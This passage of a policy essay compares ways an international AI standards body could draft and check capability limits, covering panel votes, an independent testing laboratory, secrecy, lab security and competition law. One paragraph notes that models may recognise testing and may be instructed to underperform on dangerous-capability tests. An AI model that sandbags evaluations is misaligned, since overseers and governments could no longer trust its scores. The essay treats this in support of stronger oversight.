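The proposal goes to a panel of 18 like the earlier hypothetical one, with 14 members nominated by governments and 4 by developers.

| Step | ICAO-like rules: who can change the text | ICAO-like rules: who can check it | Stricter design: who can change the text | Stricter design: who can check it |
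|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | All 18 members | Developers, who have the test results | A staff officer, who publishes each proposal with its author's name | The body's laboratory |
| Panel vote | All 18 members | Members, using developers' figures | The 14 government nominees | Members, using the laboratory's figures |
| Consultation | Governments and invited organisations, by commenting | Governments with their own test institutes | The same, plus anyone who reads the draft | Any government, using the laboratory's report |
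| Adoption | Governments | Governments, relying mainly on the panel | Governments | Governments, which can see who asked for each change |
| Approval of a model | The developer, which chooses details the rule leaves open | The home government, from the developer's report | Nobody, because the laboratory fixes the details | The laboratory and a second country |

Under the ICAO-like rules, the developers' nominees argue that ten attempts would take ten times as much computing and delay releases. Six government nominees agree and eight disagree, so with the developers' four votes the single attempt is adopted by 10 to 8. Governments then receive a draft with the original figure of 20 in the main text and the single attempt in an annex. A government with a good test institute might notice the problem. To notice it, the others would need to know that a model scoring 10 would score 65 with more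 attempts, which is information the developers hold.

Under the stricter design, the developers make the same argument but don't vote. The laboratory has run a model both ways, so every member sees both scores, and the government nominees vote 8 to 6 for ten attempts. The developers' point about cost is still valid, and one of them suggests making ten attempts at each of 20 randomly chosen networks, which takes 200 runs instead of 1,000. This is accurate enough for a model far above the limit, and the laboratory can run the full test on any model close to the limit. The suggestion improves the rule, and anyone can see who made it and why the officer accepted it.

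The approval needs as much care. The panel's July report warned that some models may recognise when they are being tested, and that a person could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A low score on the developer's own test could therefore mean very little. The laboratory would need the full records of each run, and preferably access to the model's internal workings, to check for deliberate underperformance. Even then, governments could not use the stricter design to determine whether 20 is the right limit. They could still vote for a single attempt, knowing what it meant.

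### Capacity, secrecy, participation and competition law

**An independent laboratory may lag behind developers.** The panel's July report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over the two years that ICAO takes to adopt a standard, that would mean an eleven-fold to sixty-four-fold increase. A body could let its laboratory replace the simulated networks as often as it liked while governments kept control of the limit. In an emergency, officials could lower the limit for a year, and the change would lapse unless governments confirmed it. ICAO's ban on lithium battery cargo also began as an interim measure. These measures would not give the laboratory a developer's skill at drawing out a model's full abilities, so developers should have to hand over their own best methods and results. The laboratory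 will probably remain somewhat behind, but it can still catch a misleading test.

**Openness may leak dangerous details.** Publishing the simulated networks would help attackers and ruin the test, since future models could memorise the answers during training. The body should publish the limit, the method and the comments, but keep the tasks secret. A group of officials from several governments could inspect them. Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Hatz cites research on the physicist Leó Szilárd, whose efforts to keep early work on fission secret had limited or ambiguous success, and scholars who argue that secrecy damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Thieves would also target the laboratory. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company's security could reliably stop organised cybercriminals, and a new international body would be unlikely to do better at first. Testing models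 on the developer's premises would be safer than collecting copies in one building, but the developer would then control the equipment.

**Strict rules may drive firms or states away.** Drug companies had little reason to leave WHO over its stricter rules, and AI developers would have little reason to leave if large markets required the body's approval. But developers that dislike one UN body's conflict-of-interest rules may put their effort into another instead. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was due to convene a new AI commission in July 2026, co-chaired by the chief executive of Salesforce, whose chief scientist is on the scientific panel. Common Dreams reported that the commission's members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic.

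Opposition from states is a more serious problem. The United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, calling it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, but the appointment passed 117 to 2. That panel only advises, however, and a standards body without the United States would have no authority over most of the companies it was meant to regulate. American diplomats objected to any UN involvement in AI, so weaker conflict-of-interest rules would not have won their vote. Hatz also recalls the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it appeared to cement American dominance. A body whose laboratory, experts and second reviewers all came from America and its allies would invite the same objection from China.

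**Competition law limits joint work among developers.** Rivals who agree to hold back products can break the law even if their motive is safety. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal for developers to coordinate pauses when tests find a danger, and such an agreement would need careful legal advice. An American case shows the risk in standard-setting. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes the national electrical code, so that they could vote against plastic pipes. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law, although many state governments adopt the code. American law generally protects companies that lobby a government together, but how far this protection extends to lobbying an international body is less settled.

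Developers would therefore face less legal risk if they advised and governments decided than if they voted or policed one another. They would still have to avoid exchanging commercial secrets in meetings. The body's staff could collect data from each company separately and share only combined figures, but the market has so few companies that one might still work out a rival's result from the combined figures.
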